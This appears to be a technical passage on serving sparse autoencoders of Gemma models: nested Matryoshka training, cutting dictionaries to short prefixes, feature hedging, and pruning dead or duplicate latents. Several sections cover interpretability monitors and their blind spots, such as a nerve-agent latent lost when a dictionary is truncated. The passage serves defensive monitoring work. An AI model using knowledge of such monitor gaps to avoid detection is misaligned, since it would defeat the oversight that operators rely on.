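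### Results for the full dictionary

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs, with averages of 20 to 320 active latents, and compared them with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. All of these scores come from the full dictionary, before any cut. With 40 active latents, the results against BatchTopK were:

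| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The loss of two percentage points is a rise in FVU from 0.28 to 0.30, or about 7%. When more latents were active, the damage to the model's predictions was about the same as for other designs. Absorption improved far more than reconstruction worsened, although the absorption test covers only one family of general concepts, the first letters of words.

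Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at every number of active latents, and highest of all the designs when few were active. Their detection scores were about equal to BatchTopK's. They did much better on SCR and TPP, but Chanin audited both tests and found them unreliable. A different measure supports the claim that Matryoshka latents overlap less. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder's directions from a few shared components. At the largest width they tried, it explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK's directions and 42% among the Matryoshka SAE's.

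As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. Martin-Linares and Ling report the same pattern in SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs were usually best or close to best on probing and concept removal. The two papers share an author and baseline SAEs, so SAEBench isn't an independent replication.

The advantage doesn't appear in every test. On a small model trained to play chess, where the experimenters knew the state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs recovered that state about as well as other designs. With more than 150 active latents they did slightly worse, perhaps because this model's activation vectors have only 512 entries.

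### When does the parent get its own latent?

The argument for nested training assumes that an early latent aligns with the general concept, an assumption Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. Their prediction is about the specific latents, because they use "absorption" to mean losing the children rather than the parent.

In their model, each active child contributes the parent direction $v$ plus its own perpendicular direction, scaled by $\alpha$. If $c$ children are active and every active latent costs $\lambda$, using one latent per child costs $c\lambda$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 c$. The parent alone is cheaper when

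$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}.$$

Suppose instead that nested training has already fixed the first latent to $v$. Each further latent that represents a child's own direction then reduces the reconstruction error by $\alpha^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so using it lowers the total loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$, however many children are active.

With two active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the limits are 0.5 for the ordinary dictionary and 0.25 for the nested one. At a penalty of 0.4, an ordinary SAE with a latent for each child would still distinguish the children, while the nested one would represent only the family. Nested training can therefore preserve a general concept but lose specific ones at a lower penalty. Zhang and colleagues see no conflict between this result and the low absorption scores on Gemma, which measure whether general latents fail to activate on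 some of the cases they should cover.

Zhang and colleagues call this prediction a hypothesis, though they report that tests on artificial data showed the expected shift. Their derivation uses a first prefix of one latent and requires that latent to point along the parent direction. The nested loss doesn't guarantee this, because the average activation also contains the children's directions, so the derivation needs a further assumption, such as suitably centred or symmetric data. With a first prefix of 2,048 latents and many families of concepts, a parent would also have to be useful enough to be included in that prefix.

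The alignment can fail, as in the animal example, where the best single latent points along $v + 0.28\,r_{\text{dog}} + 0.28\,r_{\text{cat}}$ instead of $v$. This reduces the first prefix's error from 0.5 to 0.36. The loss for the full dictionary pulls the latent partly back towards $v$, because the mixture reconstructs tokens about animals in general less well. Researchers call this mixing feature hedging. It affects narrow dictionaries, including short prefixes, where latents pick up parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

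A designer could stop the later prefixes from influencing the early latents during training. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a public release listed under David Chanin's name on the SAE-browsing website Neuronpedia, explains why its SAEs don't do this. In toy models, hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions, so some pressure towards absorption offsets the hedging. Bussmann and colleagues tried blocking the later prefixes' influence in SAEs trained on Gemma. Absorption fell when few latents were active, but sparse probing and loss recovered got worse.

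### Which released SAEs use nested training?

According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind used "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption in the JumpReLU models of Gemma Scope 2, its collection for the Gemma 3 models. The SAEs cover every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents at selected layers.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives neither the prefix lengths nor the formula for the nested loss. The download page for one set, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most uses and doesn't mention prefixes. Without the lengths, an operator who wants to cut one of these SAEs would have to try several cuts and measure the error after each.

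The latents have a useful order. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fired much more often than late ones, although the order wasn't strict. They also used prefixes to initialize their multi-layer models. Starting from the earliest layer, they copied a prefix of latents from each single-layer SAE, skipping any that closely matched one already copied.

McDougall and colleagues also penalized latents that fire often, which may work against the broadest latents. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. A latent for a very general concept, the kind that nested training puts first, could easily fire that often.

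Nested training also doesn't guarantee that a concept's latents stay active in every context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to compare the active latents for a noun alone with those for the same noun after one or more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay active, but the set of active latents changed much more than the meaning did. Martin-Linares and Ling also conclude that Matryoshka training leaves some faults, which they try to repair by distilling a smaller core of latents.

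The dictionaries in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* are easier to cut short because their prefix lengths are public: 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. They cover the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. The two shortest prefixes have fewer latents than the activation has entries, which makes it easier to study what an SAE learns first. One early latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responds rather noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

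### Cutting the dictionary

To serve a prefix of a trained Matryoshka SAE, an operator takes four steps:

1. Choose one of the prefix lengths from training, $m_i$.
2. Keep the first $m_i$ rows of the encoder matrix and the first $m_i$ entries of its bias.
3. Keep the matching thresholds. If each latent has its own, these are the first $m_i$. If the whole dictionary shares one, it stays the same.
4. For reconstruction or steering, keep the first $m_i$ decoder directions and the whole decoder bias. In code that stores the decoder transposed, the directions are rows. A monitor that only reads latents can skip this step.

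For Gemma 2 2B and the prefix lengths in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the encoder's cost would be:

| Latents kept | Operations per token, one layer | 16-bit encoder weights, one layer | Encoders on all 26 layers, relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 9.4 million | 9.4 MB | 4.7% |
| 6,144 | 28 million | 28 MB | 14% |
| 14,336 | 66 million | 66 MB | 33% |
| 30,720 | 142 million | 142 MB | 71% |
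| 65,536 | 302 million | 302 MB | 150% |

Cutting 65,536 latents to 2,048 divides both the arithmetic and the memory by 32. Running truncated encoders on every layer then takes less computation than running one full encoder on a single layer. A truncated encoder is just a smaller matrix, so it needs no special kernel.

Truncation shrinks the code much less than it shrinks the dictionary. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found an average of 32 active latents in the full dictionary and 22 in the first 2,304. Keeping only those first 2,304 latents would divide the encoder's work by 16 but reduce the storage needed for codes by only about a third.

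### Why the cut needs a threshold

Latents don't compete under a threshold, so the cut SAE gives its remaining latents exactly the values they would have in the full SAE. This applies to Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, which are trained with BatchTopK but run with a single threshold. The SAEs in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* are also trained with BatchTopK, and Neuronpedia lists one of them as a JumpReLU SAE, a type that uses thresholds.

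The operator has to keep the full dictionary's threshold. Recalibrating it to give the prefix alone 32 active latents, rather than 22, would lower the threshold and activate latents that the full SAE leaves off.

Per-token TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, so when the later latents are cut, their places go to weaker prefix latents that the full dictionary would have left inactive. Lowering $k$ doesn't solve this, because the number of prefix latents in the full dictionary's top $k$ varies from token to token. An operator with such an SAE would have to convert it to a fixed threshold before truncating it.

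Exact agreement also lets a server run the dictionary in two stages. It can compute the first 2,048 latents for every token, and the other 63,488 only for tokens that an early latent flags. The second stage adds to the code without changing the first stage's results. If one token in 100 is flagged, the server averages about 12 million operations per token instead of 302 million. It still has to store all 302 MB of encoder weights, but it could keep most of them outside the GPU's memory if a delay on flagged tokens is acceptable.

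## What is lost when a dictionary is cut to its first few thousand latents?

With a fixed threshold, truncation loses only what the deleted latents represented, though nested training may already have distorted the remaining latents. Peter and Søgaard tested whether nested training is needed by comparing it with a simpler way of choosing which latents to keep.

### Sorting an ordinary dictionary

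The simpler method starts from an ordinary TopK SAE. The operator measures each latent's mean squared activation over a sample of text, sorts the latents from largest to smallest, and keeps the first $G$. This needs no further training. Sorting alone doesn't change the output, because each latent's encoder row, bias and decoder direction move together.

The method works well only if a small share of the latents contributes most of the reconstruction. The power law in mean squared activation described earlier suggests that it does. Peter and Søgaard found that firing frequency also fell roughly as a power of rank in the same three TopK SAEs, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20. These SAEs had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token, respectively. With an exponent of 1, the latent at rank 2,000 fires half as often as the one at rank 1,000. The decline was slightly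 less steep in the widest SAE, so importance is spread over more latents in that dictionary.

Ranking by firing frequency was the obvious alternative, but ranking by mean squared activation gave lower reconstruction error at every cut.

The comparison used nested SAEs with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, and ordinary TopK SAEs of each width. All were trained on 50 million tokens of activations from the second layer of Gemma 2 2B.

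### Better reconstruction, lower interpretability scores

At every cut, the nested SAE reconstructed activations better than a sorted SAE of the same original width and damaged the model's predictions less. At full width, the two performed about equally. Sorting the nested SAE's latents reduced the error further, although Peter and Søgaard expect a smaller gain when training uses more prefixes.

The nested SAE's latents did worse on interpretability than those of the ordinary TopK SAEs. In simulation scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, they scored lower than the TopK latents but about as well as those of comparable Gemma Scope SAEs, and they did slightly worse than the TopK latents on fuzzing. This disadvantage may not be general, since Bussmann and colleagues found that nested and BatchTopK SAEs had similar detection scores at layer 12.

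In the nested SAE, the innermost latents had a mean simulation score of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the widest set, which includes them. If all latents counted equally, the three quarters outside the innermost set would average about 0.51. Truncation therefore keeps the latents that are easiest to explain. Peter and Søgaard suggest that the nested loss pushes the most meaningful latents to the front. Early latents also fire more often, which may account for part of the difference in scores.

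### Why a very wide dictionary cuts badly

When cut to 16,384 latents, both kinds of SAE with 65,536 latents outperformed an ordinary SAE trained with 16,384 from the start. But a sorted SAE with 32,768 latents did better than either when cut to 16,384 or 10,000. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one.

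Suppose an SAE has one latent for punctuation, which fires on 1% of tokens, and a wider SAE has ten latents for particular marks, each firing on 0.1% of tokens with the same strength. Cutting every latent that fires on fewer than 0.2% of tokens keeps the single latent but removes all ten, even though together they contributed as much to the reconstruction. Such splitting is common. Bussmann and colleagues cite work by Leask and others in which only a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the width represented new concepts.

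Feature splitting explains the sorted SAE's result better than the nested SAE's, because nested training is supposed to preserve general latents. The nested SAE may have lost some quality because the same early latents had to work in all three prefixes.

Peter and Søgaard also fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of sorted TopK SAEs, where $n$ is the original width and $g$ the number of latents kept:

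$$L = e^{-3.60 + 0.69\ln k + 0.19\ln n + 0.08\ln g + 0.02\ln k\,\ln n - 0.10\ln k\,\ln g} + e^{-2.13 - 0.13\ln k}$$

With 64 active latents and a fixed $g$, each doubling of the original width raises the first term by about a fifth. This is consistent with the 32,768-latent SAE doing better than the wider one. However, the formula also predicts that an SAE trained with 16,384 latents would beat both, which contradicts the direct comparison, so it's only a rough guide.

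Bussmann and colleagues found that the prefixes of a nested SAE with 36,864 latents explained less variance than BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at the same widths and average numbers of active latents. The prefixes also did more damage to the model's predictions, but this gap shrank as the prefix grew. An operator who needs only one small dictionary may therefore get better reconstruction by training it separately. The shortest prefix had 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary, whereas Peter and Søgaard's shortest trained prefix was a quarter of theirs.

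### The cut also reduced k

When Peter and Søgaard tested smaller dictionaries, they reduced $k$ in proportion to the width. Cutting an SAE with 65,536 latents and 256 active to a quarter of its width left only 64 active. The full SAE would have used many more than 64 of the remaining latents. If firing frequency is inversely proportional to rank, and each latent fires at most once per token, the first quarter accounts for about 84% of all activity, or 215 of the 256 active latents. On that estimate, the smaller $k$ removed another 150 or so active latents per token, although their encoder rows were still there.

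*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* contains results that help separate the two effects. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the mean squared error of TopK SAEs trained separately at three widths on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Latents | 20 active | 40 active |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 1.82 |

Compared with the widest SAE with 40 active latents, one a quarter as wide has 14% more error, and one with half as many active latents ($k$) has 29% more. These SAEs are small and were trained from scratch, not cut from larger ones, but the results suggest that much of the error in Peter and Søgaard's cuts came from the smaller $k$. Since $k$ barely affects computation, an operator has little reason to reduce it.

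In a TopK SAE, a latent's activation depends partly on the other latents, because only the k largest activations are kept. Peter and Søgaard claim that it depends only on the latent's own dot product with the input. They did not score the interpretability of the sorted SAEs separately, because sorting doesn't change the latents. But cutting a TopK SAE changes when the remaining latents fire, so the full SAE's scores may not hold for the cut one.

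The small amount of training data is another limit. In 50 million training tokens, a latent for something that occurs on one token in a million would have fired about 50 times, which gives it few examples to learn from. All the results also come from one early layer of one model.

### Feature hedging in short prefixes

Short prefixes are also prone to feature hedging, in which a latent picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced this mixing to the reconstruction loss.

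One of their examples has two perpendicular features of length 1. The parent, $f_1$, occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with its child, $f_2$, on another 10%. The SAE has a single latent, with the same direction $\ell = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$ in its encoder and decoder. Its average squared error is

$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

A latent that represents only the parent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1/0.3$, which gives an angle of about 17° and an error of 0.07. The best latent is therefore the parent plus 0.3 of the child. A penalty on active latents doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as a parent-only one.

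Features that are merely correlated can cause the same mixing, though a strong enough sparsity penalty sometimes prevents it. If two features are anticorrelated, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. In a monitor, a latent with a positive component of another feature may fire when only that other feature is present, if its threshold is low enough. A negative component makes the latent fire too weakly when both features are present, so the monitor may miss its target.

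Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption makes them differ. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and cite close agreement between the two as evidence against it. But according to Chanin and colleagues' account, hedging can still be present when the two agree.

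To measure hedging on real activations, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original for the same additional time without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, they should lose those parts once the new latents exist. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected by chance. When they added just one latent in one case, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

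The measurement was repeated on SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and some remained even at 65,536. The layer and the number of active latents mattered much less than the total number of latents.

The inner levels of a nested SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, and a prefix of 2,048 latents is in the range where hedging was worst. *SAE++* (2026) raises a related objection: a nested SAE has to reuse its early directions at every level, and these may not match the concepts each level should represent.

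The innermost latents had the highest explanation scores in Peter and Søgaard's test, although hedging might be expected to make them the hardest to explain. The innermost prefix in that test had 16,384 latents, well above the range where hedging was severe. An explanation can also predict most of a latent's activity without mentioning a small part of another feature mixed into it. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a prefix of a few thousand latents.

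Chanin and colleagues tried to reduce hedging by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. They trained nested SAEs with five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, with ten random seeds per setting. When each level had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, sparse probing scores were higher than with equal weights or ordinary training, and absorption stayed low. In artificial data, no single weight removed both hedging and absorption when some child features were much more frequent than others.

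That result applies to the full dictionary. With a factor of 0.75, the shortest prefix has only about a third of the full dictionary's weight, so it may reconstruct activations less well. The best setting for serving all the latents may therefore be wrong for a dictionary that will be cut.

Cutting an ordinary SAE after sorting its latents carries different risks. Its general latents were trained alongside many specific ones, so they should contain less hedging. But absorption may have left gaps in what the general latents detect, and the cut removes the specific latents that covered those gaps.

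### Which cut lengths have researchers tested?

No study from 2026 appears to have measured probing or detection scores at several prefix lengths of the same SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such scores for Matryoshka SAEs, but only for whole dictionaries of about 16,000 and 64,000 latents. Bolik and colleagues also used complete Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of different widths.

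*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well the latents of SAEs trained on image models matched concepts people had labelled in pictures. In one set of tests, the match was best at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs and 512 for BatchTopK SAEs. TopK SAEs improved up to 2,048 latents, and JumpReLU SAEs up to 4,096. A short dictionary can thus represent labelled concepts well, but these results don't show how quickly a language model's nested dictionary loses them as it gets shorter.

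Measuring what is lost would take fairly little compute, because every prefix uses the same trained weights. An operator could run sae-probes at each length, then test the concepts the monitor relies on.

The choice of cut point also depends on how the SAE was trained. Peter and Søgaard found that with fixed prefixes, mean squared activation stayed level within each group of latents, so the order inside a group carries little information. When they drew a new prefix length at every training step, more of the activity fell in the earliest latents and their reconstruction measures improved. Bussmann and colleagues found no such benefit. Random lengths may still be worth trying if an operator can't choose the cut point before training.

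### A concept beyond the cut

A concept doesn't have to be very rare to fall outside a short prefix. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents with 72 active per token, and firing frequency is again inversely proportional to rank. The latent at rank 2,048 then fires on about one token in 290, so keeping only the 2,048 most frequent latents loses a concept that appears on one token in 1,000. With 16,384 latents kept, the cutoff falls to about one token in 2,300. A nested SAE orders its latents less strictly by frequency, so it may keep some rarer concepts while losing more frequent ones.

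In his benchmark audit, Chanin similarly assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent of the 16,384 features in his artificial data. He uses probing tasks based on the other 12,288 as negative controls, because the SAEs aren't expected to have suitable latents for them.

Suppose a monitor is meant to detect discussion of nerve agents, which occurs on one token in 100,000. The full dictionary has a latent for nerve agents at rank 40,000 and a more general chemistry latent at rank 700, which fires on one token in 100. Keeping only the first 2,048 latents removes the nerve agent latent. The chemistry latent still fires on text about nerve agents, but it also fires on school homework, so its firing alone doesn't distinguish the two.

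Hedging, in which the chemistry latent mixes in part of the missing nerve-agent feature, doesn't help here. The share it mixes in depends on how often the two occur together. Nerve agents account for one in 1,000 chemistry tokens, so the formula above gives a share of about 0.001, and the latent's value would be almost the same for nerve agents as for any other chemistry.

The missing latent affects the reconstruction error, but an operator could measure that error only with the decoder. Even then, the error would be hard to interpret because other tokens lose latents too. In the nested SAE that Bussmann and colleagues cut to 2,304 latents, an average of ten of the 32 active latents per token lay beyond the shortest prefix. On a nerve-agent token, the missing latent would be one of about ten, and the total error wouldn't identify them.

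The monitor can't detect this gap, because its output is the same whether nerve agents are absent or it has no latent for them. To find it, the operator can run the full dictionary on a random 1% of the traffic. On a service with a billion tokens a day, that sample would contain about 100 tokens on which the nerve-agent latent fires. In the Gemma example, the sampling adds an average of about 3 million operations per token to the 9.4 million for the short prefix.

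A random 1% sample of tokens shows that the concept occurs, but misses 99% of the cases. The two-stage arrangement described earlier would catch more of them. If the rest of the dictionary runs only when the chemistry latent fires, it also runs on about 1% of tokens, but these include every nerve-agent token on which that latent fires. It misses the others, because the chemistry latent can stay off due to absorption or because the model doesn't represent the text as chemistry. The random sample would still find some of those cases because it doesn't depend on any early latent.

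Neither method helps if the full dictionary never learned the concept. In the image study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports on the latent matched to purple underparts, a rare label in a set of bird photographs. The latent retrieved four pictures, and none showed a bird with purple underparts. Retraining can also change which concepts are available. Martin-Linares and Ling point out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features each time. An operator who replaces the SAE therefore has to repeat the tests with labelled examples, even if the prefix length stays the same.

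## Which latents can be removed from a trained dictionary without harm?

Latent pruning deletes latents chosen using evidence about each one, whereas truncation deletes every latent after a certain position. To prune a latent, the operator removes its encoder row, bias, threshold and decoder direction, and keeps a list of the old positions so that existing labels still match. Deleting a tenth of the latents reduces the encoder's arithmetic and memory by a tenth. Latents that never fire are the safest to delete, followed by those that fire very rarely, and then by near-copies of other latents. The riskiest to delete are latents that fire regularly but seem to have little effect on the model's output.

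### Latents that never fire

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Deleting it leaves every code for those tokens unchanged, even under TopK, because a latent that is never among the $k$ largest never displaces another.

Dead latents persist because training can't correct them. The training signal reaches an encoder row only through the latent's own activation, so a latent that never fires stays as it is. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training starts. With $u_i$ for the encoder row of latent $i$ and $\mu$ for the average activation, they split its initial pre-activation into a constant part and a part that varies with the token:

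$$u_i \cdot x = u_i \cdot \mu + u_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate contributes about −10 to its pre-activation. The other coordinates add too little to make the total positive, so the latent never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 gets about +10 instead and fires on every token. In a TopK SAE, the latents with the largest positive contributions from this coordinate fill all $k$ places, so latents with smaller positive pre-activations stay at zero.

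The size of the problem depends on $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, which compares the length of the average activation with the typical variation between tokens. For random initial weights, the share of latents that no token in the sample can push above zero is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$ this is one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, it is 39%. A similar formula for TopK gives about 98% when 8,192 latents compete for 64 places. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for dead latents under TopK.

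Gao and colleagues reduce dead latents in two ways. They start each encoder row parallel to the latent's decoder direction, so the latent detects the same direction that it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the active latents leave and reconstructs it from dead latents alone, usually the 512 with the largest pre-activations. With $\hat{e}$ for that reconstruction, the training loss is

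$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 .$$

The dead latents then learn to represent what the rest of the dictionary misses. AuxK increases training compute by about 10% and adds none during serving.

According to Simon and colleagues, AuxK can't rescue latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because it also sets negative values to zero. They instead start the SAE's input bias at the centre of the activations to remove their constant part. On AlphaFold 3, this lowered the share of latents dead before training from 98% to under 5%.

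Dead latents also appear in SAEs trained on text embeddings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs for medical search, some of them on embeddings from Google's Gemini. The shares of dead latents in the table come from different samples, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| SAE | Latents | Prevention | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
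| Claude 3 Sonnet, work by Templeton and others | 34 million | Not compared | About 65% |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | 16 million | Parallel start and AuxK | 7% |
| Gemini embeddings, 64 active, *Explanations that Transfer* | 9,216 | No auxiliary loss | 29% |
| Gemini embeddings, 64 active, *Explanations that Transfer* | 9,216 | Auxiliary loss | 0.4% |

Raising $k$ from 64 to 256 without the auxiliary loss also cut the share of dead latents on the Gemini embeddings from 29% to 4%, as expected if many latents were dead because they didn't rank in the top $k$. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

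Good training therefore leaves few latents that can be removed without harm. If 7% of the latents in the Gemma example were dead, deleting them would cut the encoder from 302 MB to 281 MB. A dictionary with 65% dead latents would shrink by almost two thirds, but training a new one might be better. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that an SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 known biological concepts without centring the activations. With centring, an SAE with only 2,048 latents captured 100. Removing the first dictionary's dead latents would make it smaller, but wouldn't add the concepts those latents failed to learn.

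### How much can a silent latent still fire?

If a latent fires on each token independently with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So if a latent does not fire in 10 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, it would fire about 300 times in a billion tokens served.

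That bound applies to one latent chosen in advance. An operator who tests all 65,536 latents and deletes those that never fired has many chances to delete one wrongly. For the bound to hold across the whole dictionary with 95% confidence, $np$ must reach $\ln(65{,}536/0.05)$, or about 14, so a deleted latent could still fire up to about 1,400 times in a billion tokens.

A latent's activations on different tokens aren't independent. A latent for a rare disease may fire twenty times in one article and nowhere else. If it never fires in a sample of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, it could still fire in up to about 3 of every 10,000 documents. A billion served tokens make up a million such documents, so the latent could fire in 300 of them, or 6,000 times in total.

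The simplest remedy is a longer sample. If tokens are independent, lowering the bound for one latent to one firing per billion tokens requires 3 billion tokens on which it does not fire. A service that processes a billion tokens a day can collect that many in three days by running the full dictionary and keeping one counter per latent.

A latent that never fires on even a long sample may still fire when traffic changes. Its inactivity shows only that no activation in the sample pointed far enough along its encoder row. For example, if a service has only English-speaking users, a latent for Icelandic legal terms might stay inactive for years and then fire every minute after the service opens in Iceland. Under TopK, a latent can also start firing because new traffic activates its competitors less strongly.

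A latent that never fires on the operator's sample may still be worth keeping if it fired in training, because it may have learned a real concept that the sample happens to lack. If it never fired in training and received no auxiliary signal, its weights are still close to their random starting values, and any firing on new text probably means nothing. The operator should therefore count firings on both the SAE's training data and recent traffic, and delete only latents that are silent on both. The operator should also record each latent's highest pre-activation, because a latent that came close to its threshold needs only a small change in traffic to fire.

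Changes to the language model can have the same effect as changes in traffic. According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), removing weights from the model disturbs all later activations, which raises the question of when an SAE trained on the original model remains valid. An operator who compresses or fine-tunes the model should repeat the count before relying on an old list of dead latents.

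### Latents that almost never fire

Some latents that researchers count as dead still fire, but very rarely. *SynthSAEBench* found that, on artificial data, these latents fired at intervals far longer than the window used to declare them dead. They were more common when the SAE averaged only 15 active latents, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. An auxiliary loss adapted to nested training reduced their number and improved the SAE. The paper attributes these latents to poor solutions found in training rather than to rare concepts.

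In a real model, the only way to tell a badly trained latent from one for a rare concept is to read the text on which it fires. A latent that fires on one token in a million gives about ten examples in a sample of 10 million tokens. That may be enough to recognise a concept, but it gives only a rough estimate of frequency, since ten firings are consistent with anything from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million. The operator should also count firings at the $k$ used in serving, because latents that fire at $k = 128$ may almost stop firing at $k = 32$, as Balagansky and colleagues found.

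Deleting the 30,000 rare latents in the earlier example would cut the encoder from 302 MB to 164 MB and hardly change FVU. But each of those latents may be the only one for its concept. A reasonable compromise is to remove them from the live encoder and keep them in the full copy that runs on a random 1% of traffic.

### Near-duplicates

The test for duplicates that needs the least compute compares the decoder directions of two latents, using only the weights. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents takes about 10 trillion operations, roughly what Gemma 2 2B uses to process 1,900 tokens. Two latents with high cosine similarity add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but they may fire on different tokens.

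Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate similarity for activations:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of latent $j$ on a token. The measure is 1 if the two latents' values are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity puts no limit on this measure, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Their proof compares latents from different SAEs, but the same measure works within one dictionary.

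Suppose a dictionary has one latent for commas and another for full stops, and both write the same "punctuation" direction. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0. Deleting the full-stop latent as a duplicate would leave every full stop undetected. The same risk arises when feature absorption divides a feature between a general latent and a specific one, because the specific latent fires exactly where the general one fails to.

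If $\rho_{jk} = 1$, then $f_j = c f_k$ on every token for some constant $c$. The operator can then delete latent $j$ without changing the reconstruction by replacing the decoder direction of latent $k$ with $w_k + c\,w_j$, whatever the angle between the two original directions. If $\rho_{jk}$ is below 1, the best choice is $c = \mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]/\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]$, and merging loses a share $1 - \rho_{jk}^2$ of the deleted latent's mean squared activation. At $\rho_{jk} = 0.95$, that's almost 10%. Merging also makes steering less precise if the original directions differed.

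The two measures often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports an R² of 0.87 between them above a decoder similarity of 0.5, in GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Decoder similarity is therefore a good way to shortlist pairs, but the operator should check each pair's activations before merging. Those dictionaries were very small, and the two measures may agree less in a wide one with many closely related latents.

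An ordinary SAE may contain few duplicates, since Mudide and colleagues found none in their TopK SAE. Any duplicates may also be important latents. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the latents making up the largest shares of a token's total activation were more redundant and less interpretable. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent latents supplied 7.8% of that total. Merging a few such latents would save almost no computation and could distort the reconstruction of many tokens if the latents were not exact duplicates.

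### Latents with little effect on the output

A latent can fire often and still hardly change what the model predicts. Deleting latent $j$ from the reconstruction removes $f_j w_j$ from the activation. If $g$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j \approx -f_j\,(g \cdot w_j).$$

Deleting a latent with a value of 4 and a gradient of 0.05 along its direction would change the loss by about 0.2. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent on a token, whereas measuring the changes directly would take a separate forward pass for each latent. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, because the gradient shifts as the activation moves.

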